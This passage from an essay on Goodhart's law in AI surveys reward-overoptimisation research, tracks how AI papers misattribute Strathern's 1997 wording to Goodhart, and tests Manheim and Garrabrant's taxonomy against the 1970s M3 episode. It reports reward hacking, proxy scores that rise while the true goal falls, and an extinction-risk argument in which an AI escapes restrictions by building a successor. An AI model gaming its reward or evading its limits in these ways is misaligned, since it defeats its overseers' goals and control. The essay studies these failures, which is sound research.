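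In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often the true reward fell when they optimised a proxy, using simulations of many small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They generated pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of their 30,400 results, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. The percentage depends on their choice of worlds and counts even tiny drops, but it shows that the strong version of the law doesn't always hold. The paper quotes both the 1975 and the 1997 sentence, though neither describes a rise and fall.

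Karwowski and colleagues also give a geometric explanation. In their picture, each possible way of behaving is like a point in a room, where the true reward increases to the north and the proxy increases to the north-east. An agent that walks north-east increases both until it reaches a wall, and then it can only slide along the wall. If the wall runs east and slightly south, the agent keeps increasing the proxy but loses true reward. They used this picture to derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the loss.

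### Why rare, huge errors matter

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang examined the noise explanation that Gao and colleagues had left open. They also quote both sentences, and they turn the 1997 one into a question about correlation. They use the regressional model, with an error that is independent of the goal *G*, to study the correlation between *G* and the proxy *M* among the options with the highest *M*. They call the result a weak Goodhart's law if this correlation approaches zero and a strong one if it becomes negative.

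The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare, which is described by the error's tail. Suppose half of all options are good (*G* = 1), half are worthless (*G* = 0), and a chooser keeps every option whose proxy score reaches a threshold. The error is either normal with a standard deviation of 1, exponential with an average of 1, or a power law in which the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³, for *x* of at least 1.

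| Error | Good options among those kept, bar at 2 | Bar at 10 | Bar at 100 | Average score with the bar at 10: good, worthless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 87% | Over 99.9% | Almost 100% | 10.11, 10.10 |
| Exponential | 73% | 73% | 73% | 11, 11 |
| Power law | 89% | 58% | 51% | 14.5, 15 |

When errors are normally distributed, an error of 10 is thousands of times rarer than one of 9, so an option that reaches 10 is almost certainly good. When they follow a power law, an error of 10 is nearly as common as one of 9, so being good hardly improves an option's chance of reaching 10. In the last row, the worthless options that reach 10 even have higher scores on average than the good ones that do, which is the negative correlation of the strong law.

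El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved similar results for other combinations of goal and error distributions. When both are normal, the correlation among top scores goes to zero, but extremely slowly. When both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the thicker tail. If the goal does, the proxy becomes an excellent guide among top scores, and if the error does, the correlation there turns negative.

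They also suggest, as a rule of thumb for power-law errors, selecting no smaller a fraction than about √(1/*ρ*² − 1), where *ρ* is the overall correlation between goal and proxy. Even at a correlation as high as 0.9, the smallest fraction this allows is the top 48% (they print 49%). At 0.99 it is the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe further optimisation under the strong law as harmful. In the power-law row, it is harmful only compared with stopping earlier, since the share of good options falls from 89% towards 50%, its level before any selection. To make the goal worse than it would be with no selection, they had to let the error depend on the goal, and they constructed a case in which worse options have errors with thicker tails. The goal then falls without limit as the proxy rises, even though the error averages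 zero at every value of the goal.

Their simulation of a recommendation system also has such a dependence. In it, the system's designers underestimate how much recommendations change a user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the goal, while the best algorithm scored 56,539. They caution that such a simple model isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

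El-Mhamdi and Hoang believed they were the first to link the law mathematically to the tail of the error's distribution. Their paper is dated October 2024, after Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa published the same link in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang may have had the result earlier. According to a footnote, their paper stalled while one of them worked at Google, because it mentioned YouTube.

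*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applied Goodhart's law to a common safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence meant to keep a language model close to its original behaviour. If the original model produces an answer with an extreme proxy score of 1,000 once in a billion times, and the trained model produces it once in a thousand, the average score rises by about 1. The divergence is only about 0.013, far less than the 0.19 for picking the better of two answers. When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can therefore get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no penalty while being no more useful than before.

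Kwa and Thomas call this "catastrophic Goodhart". A reader of the original post objected that ending up where one started is not a catastrophe. They replied that they meant the name to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the term for an AI system losing an old skill when it learns a new one.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. Light-tailed errors that are independent of the goal shouldn't make gold scores fall, so this result supports Gao and colleagues' view that extremal Goodhart made theirs fall.

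Independence is the weak point, as Kwa and colleagues accept. A comment under the post gives an example in which the goal is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for options within 1 of the average and zero for all others. If every option had the noisy error, a higher bar would keep finding better options. Removing the error from the best and worst options ruins this, because nearly everything that passes a high bar is then a mediocre option with a lucky error. (The comment gives the average goal value of these options as 0 in the limit. It should be 1, since they cluster at the upper edge of the noisy range.)

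### Strong, weak and benign

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They also start from the 1997 sentence, but sort outcomes mainly by what happens to the goal:

| Version | Correlation among top proxy scores | Goal under strong optimisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Reaches its maximum |
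| Benign | Goes to zero | Reaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

Their main theorem assumes that the goal and the error are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. As the bar *m* rises, the correlation between the goal and the measure among the options above it goes to zero, whatever the covariance. But in the benign version of the law, where *a* is greater than *b*, the average goal keeps rising and is roughly *m* × (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, a bar of 10 gives an average goal of about 8 if the error is independent, 7.3 if *c* is 0.2 and 9.4 if *c* is −0.2.

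In their other case, the goal is exponentially distributed with an average of 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. The average goal above a high bar *m* is then about (*η*/*m*)^(*b* − 1), where *η* is the smallest possible error and *b* now sets the thickness of the error's tail. If *η* is 1 and the bar is 10, the average goal is about 0.01 when *b* is 3, and about 0.001 when *b* is 4, which gives a thinner tail. Thinner tails therefore lower the average goal here, the opposite of what one would expect from the earlier results.

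Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse only these two kinds of dependence, although the subtitle calls the formalisation "independence-free". *Take Goodhart Seriously* similarly points out that the work on tails in general covers only specific families of distributions.

By 2025, then, three works had used "strong" for different things:

| Work | What the strong version means |
| --- | --- |
| Sohl-Dickstein, 2022 | The goal ends up much worse than without optimisation |
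| El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024 | Goal and proxy are negatively correlated among top scores |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025 | The goal falls to its minimum |

The case in the power-law row of the earlier table counts as strong by the 2024 definition but only weak by the 2025 one, because half of the options kept are still good.

### Results from 2026

Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for how the amount of training data affects the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposed one. In its theory, the largest possible gain in the gold score grows as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. More data therefore raises this maximum very slowly. Squaring the number of comparisons, say from 500 to 250,000, raises it by about 41%.

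Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, against 57% for a straight line. But the plain logarithm accounted for 99.0%, so the experiment hardly distinguishes between the two logarithmic fits. They treat overoptimisation as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, and their theory explains how high the peak can be but not how far the gold score falls after it.

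*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that the rise and fall is remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) is more cautious about the effect of the language model's own size, noting that Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. It also cites a study of methods that train directly on preferences, in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion.

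In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove the bleakest result, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. The theorem is much closer to Sohl-Dickstein's strong version than to the 1997 sentence, which they say it formalises, because the agent would do better if it ignored the proxy.

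They also prove what they call Goldilocks' law: however little information is available, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently limited agent improves on the present state of affairs. The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists. The agent's makers would still have to find it and know how tightly to limit the agent.

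## Quotation and misquotation in AI papers, 2016 to 2026

The researchers who measured and proved versions of the law mostly began with the 1997 sentence, but writers on AI attribute that sentence to different people. The table below sorts twenty texts that state the law, eleven of them from 2025 or 2026. They are mostly research papers, along with two textbooks, an OpenAI blog post and a technical report from Meta. None is a system card, the document in which an AI company describes a new model and its safety tests.

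Some of the twenty texts are well-known works, and the rest came up in searches for the law's wording. Those searches are more likely to find papers that use the familiar wording, so this sample can't show how common each habit is. Each text counts once, based on the passage where it states the law, though some may credit other people elsewhere.

| How the text gives the law | 2018–2024 | 2025–2026 | Total |
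| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 sentence, signed as Goodhart's words | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1997 sentence or a close paraphrase, no author or source | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The same, with a citation of Goodhart | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| The same, credited to Strathern | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| The same, credited to Hoskin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, with only a numbered reference (left unsorted) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1975 sentence | 2 | 1 | 3 |
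| All | 9 | 11 | 20 |

Texts about the law itself handle its sources best. Of the seven with Goodhart's name in their titles, four credit Strathern and two others quote the 1975 sentence. The seventh, the OpenAI blog post, introduces the 1997 sentence with "Goodhart's law famously says" and gives its origin only as economics. Of the other thirteen texts, only three credit Strathern or Hoskin or quote the 1975 sentence.

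El-Mhamdi co-wrote two of the five texts that credit Strathern, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* builds on both, so the five are not all independent checks of the sources.

### One misquotation and four unclear citations

The clearest misquotation is in *Elephant in the Room*, a paper about reward models by Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024). They open a section with Strathern's 1997 sentence as an epigraph, signed "Charles Goodhart". They then write that Goodhart first stated the principle in the context of economic policy, and repeat the sentence. Their references include the 1984 reprint of Goodhart's paper but nothing by Strathern.

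Their introduction cites Manheim and Garrabrant's paper for the law, and the first footnote of that paper quotes Goodhart's 1975 sentence correctly.

The same mistake appears in teaching material outside the sample. TDWI's *Goodhart's Law and AI* (2026), an explainer for people who work with data, presents the 1997 sentence as an observation Goodhart made about monetary policy in the 1970s. *Reward Hacking and Goodhart's Law*, an anonymous course page, calls that sentence "Goodhart's original formulation".

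Four texts from 2025 and 2026 cite Goodhart for the 1997 sentence or something close to it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did much the same in 2016. It is often hard to tell whether this is a mistake, because a citation next to the words "Goodhart's law" may only show where the law comes from.

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025), a paper on comparing AI models with brains, is the most misleading of the four. It names the law, cites Goodhart's 1975 paper, and then gives the 1997 sentence in quotation marks, so most readers will assume the sentence comes from the 1975 paper.

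*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) cites both the 1984 reprint and Manheim and Garrabrant just before its version of the sentence. Each source contains Goodhart's 1975 sentence, but not this one.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026), which discusses how AI could make research easier to verify, also cites the 1984 reprint for a paraphrase of the 1997 sentence.

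*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, also cites the 1984 reprint, but presents its own wording only as a way the law "can be stated". In that wording, an "auxiliary measure" becomes an "optimization target". The paper's example, like Strathern's, is about degree: the more people teach to the test, the less useful the scores become.

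### Texts that name nobody

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, introduces the 1997 sentence with "Goodhart's Law states" and doesn't name the sentence's author. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* does the same. This isn't a misquotation, because neither paper attributes the words to Goodhart himself, but a reader who knows that the law comes from an economist will probably credit him with the sentence.

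*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one of the textbooks, also names nobody, but it softens the claim to say that a measure that becomes a target "can stop being a good measure". The paper on peer review also uses "can". This wording is easier to defend than the 1997 sentence, because a measure that stays good after becoming a target is no longer a counterexample. It is also weaker than Goodhart's "will tend to", which is a prediction rather than only a warning.

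### Careful writers and their mistakes

Of the twenty papers, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's gives the fullest credit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* opens with the 1997 sentence, attributes it to "anthropologist Marilyn Strathern" as the best-known rephrasing of the law, and then gives the 1975 sentence as the original. But the abstract, which is all that many people read, quotes the 1997 sentence without naming her.

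Majka and El-Mhamdi trace the law from Goodhart's remark through Hoskin's reformulation to Strathern's popularisation. In places they call it "Goodhart-Strathern's law", a name no one else uses, but their title and table have only "Goodhart's law". They also misspell Strathern's first name, Marilyn, as "Marylin".

In his paper on designing metrics, which puts Campbell before Goodhart, Manheim calls Marilyn Strathern "Mary Strathern". He also writes that Campbell and Goodhart both identified a failure that she "later paraphrased", which makes Campbell a source of her sentence. There is no evidence for this. Strathern named only Goodhart's law, and her references don't include Campbell.

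In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton write that the law "in its modern formulation was first introduced in Hoskin", with key ideas from Campbell in 1969 and Goodhart in 1975. This is fair to Hoskin, whose version came first, and it dates Campbell's contribution better than citing only the 1979 reprint does. But they leave out Strathern, whose sentence they use.

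The remark by Gao and colleagues may have caused a newer error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models with human ratings, correctly quotes the 1975 sentence as Goodhart's and aptly says that it "colloquially evolved" into the 1997 sentence. But the book cites Hoskin for the 1997 sentence, though Hoskin's wording is different. Lambert cites Gao and colleagues in the same chapter, and a quick reader of their remark could conclude that Hoskin wrote the sentence.

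Lambert's bibliography also credits the 1984 reprint to two people, "C. A. Goodhart and C. Goodhart", probably because an automatic citation tool listed the same person twice. The slides for *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book course repeat both errors and cite "Goodhart & Goodhart, 1984".

The oddest error concerns the strong version of the law, Sohl-Dickstein's 2022 claim that effective optimisation makes the goal itself worse. The web note *Goodhart's Law Corrupts Every Metric* quotes his sentence but attributes it to Strathern's 1997 article. It then quotes her real sentence as "the original formulation", without naming an author. The note also says that the strong version comes from the idea of overfitting in machine learning, although Strathern's article is about the auditing of British universities.

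At least one LessWrong reader tried to trace the wording to its source. After finding that the familiar version seemed to be Strathern's paraphrase, the reader posted a request for Hoskin's chapter on the forum and on Reddit, quoting the passage in which Strathern credits Hoskin. Another user ordered a scan. Hoskin's version is in the first lines of the chapter, so anyone who opens it can see that Lambert's citation is wrong.

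### The case for not caring

Majka and El-Mhamdi call the 1997 sentence "a famous adage in policy-making" in their abstract. People shorten adages and adapt them to their own work, and nobody expects them to cite a source.

Goodhart seems content with Strathern's wording. He writes in his encyclopedia entry that she "restated the same concept", and McIntyre had described Strathern's version in similar terms years earlier. Goodhart has the most right to object, so if he thinks the two sentences express one idea, it seems fussy for anyone else to insist on the difference.

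The mistake also seems to do little harm in experiments. Liu and colleagues make it most clearly in the sample, but they handled the underlying problem sensibly. They compared reward models' scores with human ratings of the same answers and found that Starling-34B's scores matched the ratings reasonably well and GPT-J's matched them poorly. They therefore used Starling-34B to judge language models they had trained with other reward models, and used GPT-4 to judge a language model they had trained with Starling-34B's scores. Someone who knew the 1975 sentence would have done the same, because a score that developers have trained on is a poor measure of the result.

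Their main result didn't depend on the quotation either. They trained the same language model with four reward models of similar size. The least accurate picked the better answer 46% of the time on a mixed test set, slightly worse than guessing, and the most accurate did so 78% of the time. Human judges compared the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the original data:

| Reward model used in training | Accuracy on the mixed test | Human judges: win | Tie | Lose |
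| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beaver-7B | 46% | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70% | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72% | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78% | 80% | 18% | 2% |

Better reward models gave better results, and Liu and colleagues cite Goodhart's law only as a limit on this finding that they didn't test.

Meta's team took equally sensible precautions, none of which depended on who first worded Goodhart's law. They asked three annotators to rate answers on a seven-point scale and found that their reward models' scores broadly agreed with the ratings. They then cited the law and added a second, more general reward model, trained on other data, in case those scores drifted from what people wanted. They also had GPT-4 compare the finished system with ChatGPT, because their own reward model might favour the system it had helped to train. Llama 2's lead was smaller with GPT-4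 as the judge, but it still won more than 60% of the time.

### The case for getting it right

Goodhart accepts that Strathern expressed the same concept, but he quotes the sentence as hers. His endorsement therefore supports using her words but gives little support for attributing them to him.

A second argument is that the 1997 wording hides the relationship that the 1975 sentence is about. A reader who sees only "a good measure" may not ask what it measures, or whether anyone has checked the link between the two. This is probably true of casual readers, but the sample shows little sign of it among specialists, who seem to restore the relationship when they need it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* and *Take Goodhart Seriously* both give the familiar version and then explain the law as the weakening of a correlation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang built their mathematics on that correlation.

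The wording could still influence which remedy people think of first, though it doesn't dictate the remedy. An essay on language models in science, excerpted on Giovanni Ambrosioni's website, calls it "hopelessly clichéd" to invoke Goodhart's law against citation counts, and argues that people who do so look for better measures and miss the real problem. The 1997 sentence does make the measure sound like the problem, whereas the 1975 sentence mentions pressure, which people could reduce. But *Take Goodhart Seriously* quotes the 1997 sentence and proposes limiting optimisation, either by stopping training early or by restricting what the model can represent.

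Accurate citation matters mainly because Goodhart's name can lend an economist's authority to claims about machines that he never made. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that more capable AI systems carry a greater risk of misalignment, largely as a result of Goodhart's law, and cites the 1984 reprint, which is about British monetary policy. The claim may well be right, but the evidence for it has to come from work on AI, such as the reward-model experiments of Gao and colleagues. The anonymous course page describes those experiments and concludes that "the fall is inevitable", although Karwowski and colleagues saw no such fall in most of their simulations. The page then attributes the 1997 sentence to Goodhart.

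Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, use the name for something much larger. Their "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is the hypothesis that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity". They set out an argument for it in four steps:

1. People can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as happiness are hard to define in terms of basic physics.
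2. An AI with a misspecified goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment.
4. Restrictions on the AI would fail if it were powerful enough, for example because it could act through other people or build a successor.

Only the first step of the argument resembles anything in the law's history, and none of the steps is about an observed statistical regularity. Kovarik and colleagues say they don't know whether the hypothesis is true. They conclude that a model able to test the argument would have to be very complicated. Among other things, it would need an environment that the AI can take apart and outcomes that represent human extinction, and researchers would still have to be able to work out the AI's best strategy. They still call the hypothesis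 a law, and a reader who meets the phrase elsewhere could easily suppose that economists had established a milder version.

A paper can credit an idea to the wrong person without quoting anyone. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) separates a "Goodhart regime", in which an AI shifts effort towards whatever its evaluators check, from a "Campbell regime", in which it degrades the evaluation itself. It credits Goodhart and Campbell with identifying the corresponding phenomena in social science. But the companies that inflated M3 weren't shifting effort towards anything the Bank of England checked. The employment office staff in one of Campbell's examples did shift their effort this way, holding hurried interviews to raise the number of cases they handled, so that example belongs in the regime named after Goodhart.

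Correct quotation would not prevent this kind of borrowing, because Goodhart's name adds authority with or without the famous sentence. *Take Goodhart Seriously* credits Goodhart and Strathern properly, and still writes of a "Goodhart breakpoint" beyond which more optimisation does harm, in an argument that ends with people losing control of AI. But a reader who knows that the sentence comes from an anthropologist writing about exam results is less likely to mistake it for an economic finding.

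Wrong credit can also be a sign that nobody checked the source, in which case other details may be wrong too. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper about unnoticed measurement failures, describes the gold scores of Gao and colleagues as human preferences, but they came from another reward model. This error matters more than failing to credit the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, because it makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

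## What the taxonomies added to Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

The modern categories may refine Goodhart's idea, or they may describe a different subject under his name. Manheim and Garrabrant partly conceded that the subject is different. In a footnote to their 2018 paper, they wrote that Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the Lucas critique had never been formally defined, so their own categories "do not match what was originally discussed". This is unfair to Lucas, whose paper contains many equations. Manheim and Garrabrant promised a separate paper on how the categories relate to the originals.

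That paper doesn't seem to have appeared. Manheim mentioned no such paper when he replied to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* in December 2019 with a list of his later work. The closest to it is the final version of his article on designing metrics, published in the journal *Patterns* in October 2023. He discusses Campbell, Goodhart and Lucas in a few sentences and sorts the problems with metrics into unsuitable data, imperfect correlation, misused correlation and confused goals, instead of using the four categories of 2018.

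Manheim also credits different people in successive versions. In his 2018 text, pupils who sit at the front of a class get better grades, so a teacher moves the weakest pupils there. The link between seats and grades will probably disappear, and Manheim credits Goodhart with noticing this kind of failure. If the teacher instead awards marks for sitting at the front, the pupils themselves react, and he credits that case to Campbell. This is a good way to divide the credit, but Manheim mentions only Campbell in the corresponding passage of the 2020 version.

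Other writers have ignored the footnote. Thomas and Uminsky describe the four failure modes as "all contained in Goodhart's Law".

### Four tests of an addition

A category adds something to the originals if it passes at least one of these tests:

- It describes a mechanism that earlier writers had missed.
- It extends the law to cases that the earlier versions did not cover.
- It draws a distinction that changes the remedy.
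- It gives a condition under which the law fails.

The table compares the categories with what people had already written.

| Category | Goodhart | Campbell | Lucas | Older statistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Absent | One example, about children who took a test on a bad day | Absent | Regression to the mean, 1885 |
| Extremal | Not in the 1975 sentence, but in his recollections of M3 | Absent | In part: old data can't show how people will behave under an untried policy | Extrapolation beyond the data |
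| Causal | Present, without a mechanism | One example, the German divorce law of 1900 | His main subject | Correlation without causation |
| Adversarial | Only in his later accounts | His main subject | Absent: people adjust, but nobody manipulates a figure | Not a statistical question |

None of the four mechanisms was new in 2017. Even the regressional one appears in Campbell's 1976 paper, in the rumour about teaching programmes that admitted only the lowest scorers. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton (2020) calls the causal one a well-known error in economics and political science that AI researchers had not widely labelled.

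### When nobody reacts

The taxonomies arguably widened the law's scope. Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas all wrote about people responding to a change in a rule or policy. Banks, police officers and investors changed their behaviour, which made the figures unreliable. Regressional and extremal Goodhart can occur without anyone responding. A firm that picks the most promising of a thousand oil fields will probably be disappointed, even though measuring the fields doesn't change them.

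This matters for AI because the reward model that scores a language model's answers has no interests and doesn't react. If Goodhart's law were only about people who respond to policy, it would not apply to the simplest experiments on reward models, in which researchers pick the highest-scoring of many answers.

Statisticians can reply that they already had both ideas, since Galton had described regression to the mean and introductory courses warn against extrapolation. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that a form of extremal Goodhart occurs in statistics as "out of sample prediction", and Demski and Garrabrant relate the difference between the regressional and extremal kinds to the classical distinction between interpolation and extrapolation.

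The reply is right about the ingredients but leaves out the effect of optimisation on them. The doctor in the earlier example predicts the benefit of two doses almost correctly, but choosing the dose with the highest predicted benefit leads to ten doses, which do no good. An ordinary forecaster might stay within the data, but an optimiser goes beyond it whenever the proxy is highest there, and often picks the point where the error is largest.

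That point goes beyond both the originals and the textbook warning, but it predates the taxonomies. It appears in the essay about the mango made of DNA and in Yudkowsky's "Goodhart's Curse", and Smith and Winkler proved the version for noisy estimates in 2006. Garrabrant's contribution was to separate the noise from the extrapolation and name each.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional category doesn't belong under Goodhart's name at all. Suppose taller basketball players are better on average at every height, but height is an imperfect guide. A coach who picks by height won't get the best player. But height is no worse a guide than it was before the coach used it, so the 1997 sentence doesn't apply, and the regularity still holds, so the 1975 sentence doesn't either. (The post mentions that the correlation usually falls when one looks only at tall players,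 and sets this aside as a technicality.)

The critic considers two ways to redefine the law. A broad definition would count any failure to get the best result from an imperfect proxy. The critic prefers a narrow definition, which would count only failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation makes inevitable. Under the narrow definition, regressional Goodhart would count only if the error were larger than people expected.

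This criticism is sound. A category that includes every inexact measurement extends the law to almost everything, and Manheim and Garrabrant accept this when they write that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided". The extremal category is a more useful extension because it covers cases in which a good guide becomes a bad one.

The same critic finds the adversarial category too broad and would at least separate two ways of setting bad incentives. In one, the behaviour that earns the highest reward isn't what the designer wanted. In the other, the behaviour the designer wanted does earn the most, but the rewards along the way teach the agent to do something else. The post quotes a case of an AI agent learning to cross a room. The agent could easily lose points by exploring and rarely gained any, while walking out of bounds ended the attempt with a score of zero, so it learned to leave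 at once. A designer would correct the two mistakes differently, but the four categories have no obvious place for the distinction.

### Remedies and conditions

The taxonomies are most useful on remedies, because different kinds of failure need different ones. Goodhart's 1975 sentence contains no advice, and Lucas offered one remedy for one kind of failure. Demski and Garrabrant's Bayesian adjustment for the regressional kind would not stop a factory manager from making tiny nails. Keeping the metric secret might, but it would not reduce random noise.

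Ashton's experiment shows that the causal category can matter in practice. He built a simple example in which something correlated with the goal does not reliably cause it, and tested two standard kinds of reinforcement learning on it. The method that can learn from behaviour other than its own current behaviour treated the correlation as causal, while the method that learns only from its own current behaviour did not. This is a single toy case, but it gives developers something to check before choosing an algorithm.

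Manheim didn't organise his own advice by category, though. The 2018 version of his article on metrics has a table of eleven strategies, including secrecy, randomisation and using several metrics at once. He rates each by its effect on speed, simplicity, fairness and resistance to corruption, not by the Goodhart effect it would prevent.

The categories give few conditions under which the law fails. The extremal category implies that a proxy is safe within the range where people have checked it, but a regulator may not know where that range ends. The adversarial category implies that a measure is safe if nobody gains by manipulating it, and Campbell had already made that point by comparing Chicago's votes with its census. Garrabrant's test for the causal kind is more helpful, because a regulator can use it to check whether selecting cases without intervening in the system would avoid the problem.

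The condition for noise came later, when *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* tied the outcome to how common huge errors are. Lucas had given a different kind of condition in 1976. In his notation, an old equation remains valid under a new policy if its parameters *θ* don't depend on the policy *λ*. He had thus formalised much of the causal part a year after Goodhart's joke, so when Majka and El-Mhamdi write that Goodhart's law remained unformalised until recent years, that is true only of the law under its own name.

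### Which kind of failure was M3?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests testing the scheme by sorting real examples into it. Goodhart's original example is the obvious one to try, but it is hard to classify.

The Bank of England published its own diagnosis before Goodhart's law existed. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), Hacche fitted equations to data up to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. His equation for M3 predicted too little money in nine of the ten, and eight of those errors were statistically significant, compared with only two of the errors for M1. Over the whole period M1 grew by about 20%, M3 by about 75% and companies' holdings of M3 by about 100%.

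Hacche listed three possible explanations: the equations had the wrong form or left something out, the estimates were inaccurate, or the structure of the economy had changed. He thought the last explained most of it, because the 1971 reform had led the big banks to compete for large deposits. To check, he added the interest rate on certificates of deposit (tradable receipts for bank deposits) and refitted the equations to data up to the end of 1972. The results were plausible with that rate included, but without it the new equation for M3 implied that people's money holdings would never settle down.

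He also compared Britain with Canada, which had abolished its own bankers' cartel in 1967. Over the next two years, Canada's money supply behaved much as Britain's did after 1971. No central bank published a monetary target until years later, so the Canadian case supports the view that a change of rules can upset these equations without a target.

With this evidence, the categories compare as follows.

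Goodhart's 2014 paper supports the extremal reading. He recalled that the cartel had fixed the pattern of interest rates for decades, so the Bank had "no experience of how shifts in relativities might influence monetary developments". The gap between loan and deposit rates then moved outside the range in the data. But in Manheim and Garrabrant's account, the regulator reaches unfamiliar conditions by selecting for a high proxy score, and the Bank was not trying to make M3 as large as possible. So the episode involves extrapolation but not the selection that is supposed to cause it.

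Most popular retellings imply the adversarial reading, which only partly fits what the banks did. In a normal cobra effect, the agent finds a cause of the metric that was "unobserved or constant" when the regulator studied the system, and changes that cause in order to raise the metric. The gap between loan and deposit rates was such a cause, but the banks narrowed it to win customers, and nobody rewarded them for a larger M3.

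The causal reading fits M3 best. Manheim and Garrabrant define it as a collapse caused by the regulator's action, as the Bank's reform was. But the Bank removed a rule, and a cause that had been constant began to vary. That matches none of their three subtypes, because the Bank did not set a shared cause of money and incomes, hold an intermediate step fixed or alter the figures.

*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* offers a rival scheme that handles this detail more neatly. It treats every Goodhart failure as a mistaken belief about a causal diagram, and sorts the failures by whether the mistake concerns structure (which things affect which), the form of the relationship or the random variation. The M3 failure would be a mistake about structure, because the equation left out the effect of the interest-rate gap on money. But Goodhart had warned in February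 1971 that M3 would mislead the Bank, so the failure happened even though someone inside the institution held the right belief.

Classifying the episode separates two failures that the 1975 sentence groups together. "Pressure … for control purposes" covers both the reform of 1971 and the later corset. The reform was a causal failure. The banks' evasion of the corset was a cobra effect, because they moved business out of the figure that determined the penalty. The two needed different remedies, since a better equation might have helped in 1972 but would not have stopped banks from hiding deposits in 1979.

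Goodhart observed that each country's preferred measure failed worst. Luck may have played a part in this, and the regressional category also provides a name for that effect.

But the classification leaves out that the Bank used the equation to justify the reform that broke it, which is the most interesting part of the story. It also adds little to Hacche's diagnosis, which was more specific and came with a test. Hacche was puzzled that personal holdings of M3 stayed close to his predictions until early 1973, more than a year after the rules changed, and then departed from them badly. The classification doesn't explain this either.

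### What dropped out

Manheim and Garrabrant quote Campbell's law in full, but they define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of a statistical relationship. That definition does not always cover Campbell's second claim, that the work itself suffers.

In the school example, suppose the teacher cancels lessons to make time for coaching. Every pupil's knowledge falls by 5 points, taking the average from 65 to 60, and every exam score rises by 10, taking the average from 65 to 75. The correlation between knowledge and scores is still 0.88, because all the pupils have moved by the same amounts, so there has been no Goodhart effect by the 2018 definition. The story of the cobras, in which the reward leaves more snakes than before, shows that Manheim and Garrabrant knew about this kind of harm, but their equations have no term for it.

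The taxonomy also lacks a counterpart to Lucas's search for relationships that survive a change of policy. It lists ways to fail, which isn't enough to identify the relationships that will last.

Goodhart later took up Lucas's project. Hennessy and Goodhart imagine a statistician who builds a prediction formula from unmanipulated data and then publishes it, which lets people manipulate the inputs. Suppose a lender predicts borrowers' reliability, and each extra point on some input raises the prediction by 2. An applicant who inflates the input by *a* points gains 2*a* at a cost of, say, 2*a*². The applicant's best choice is *a* = 0.5, which raises the prediction by 1 and costs 0.5.

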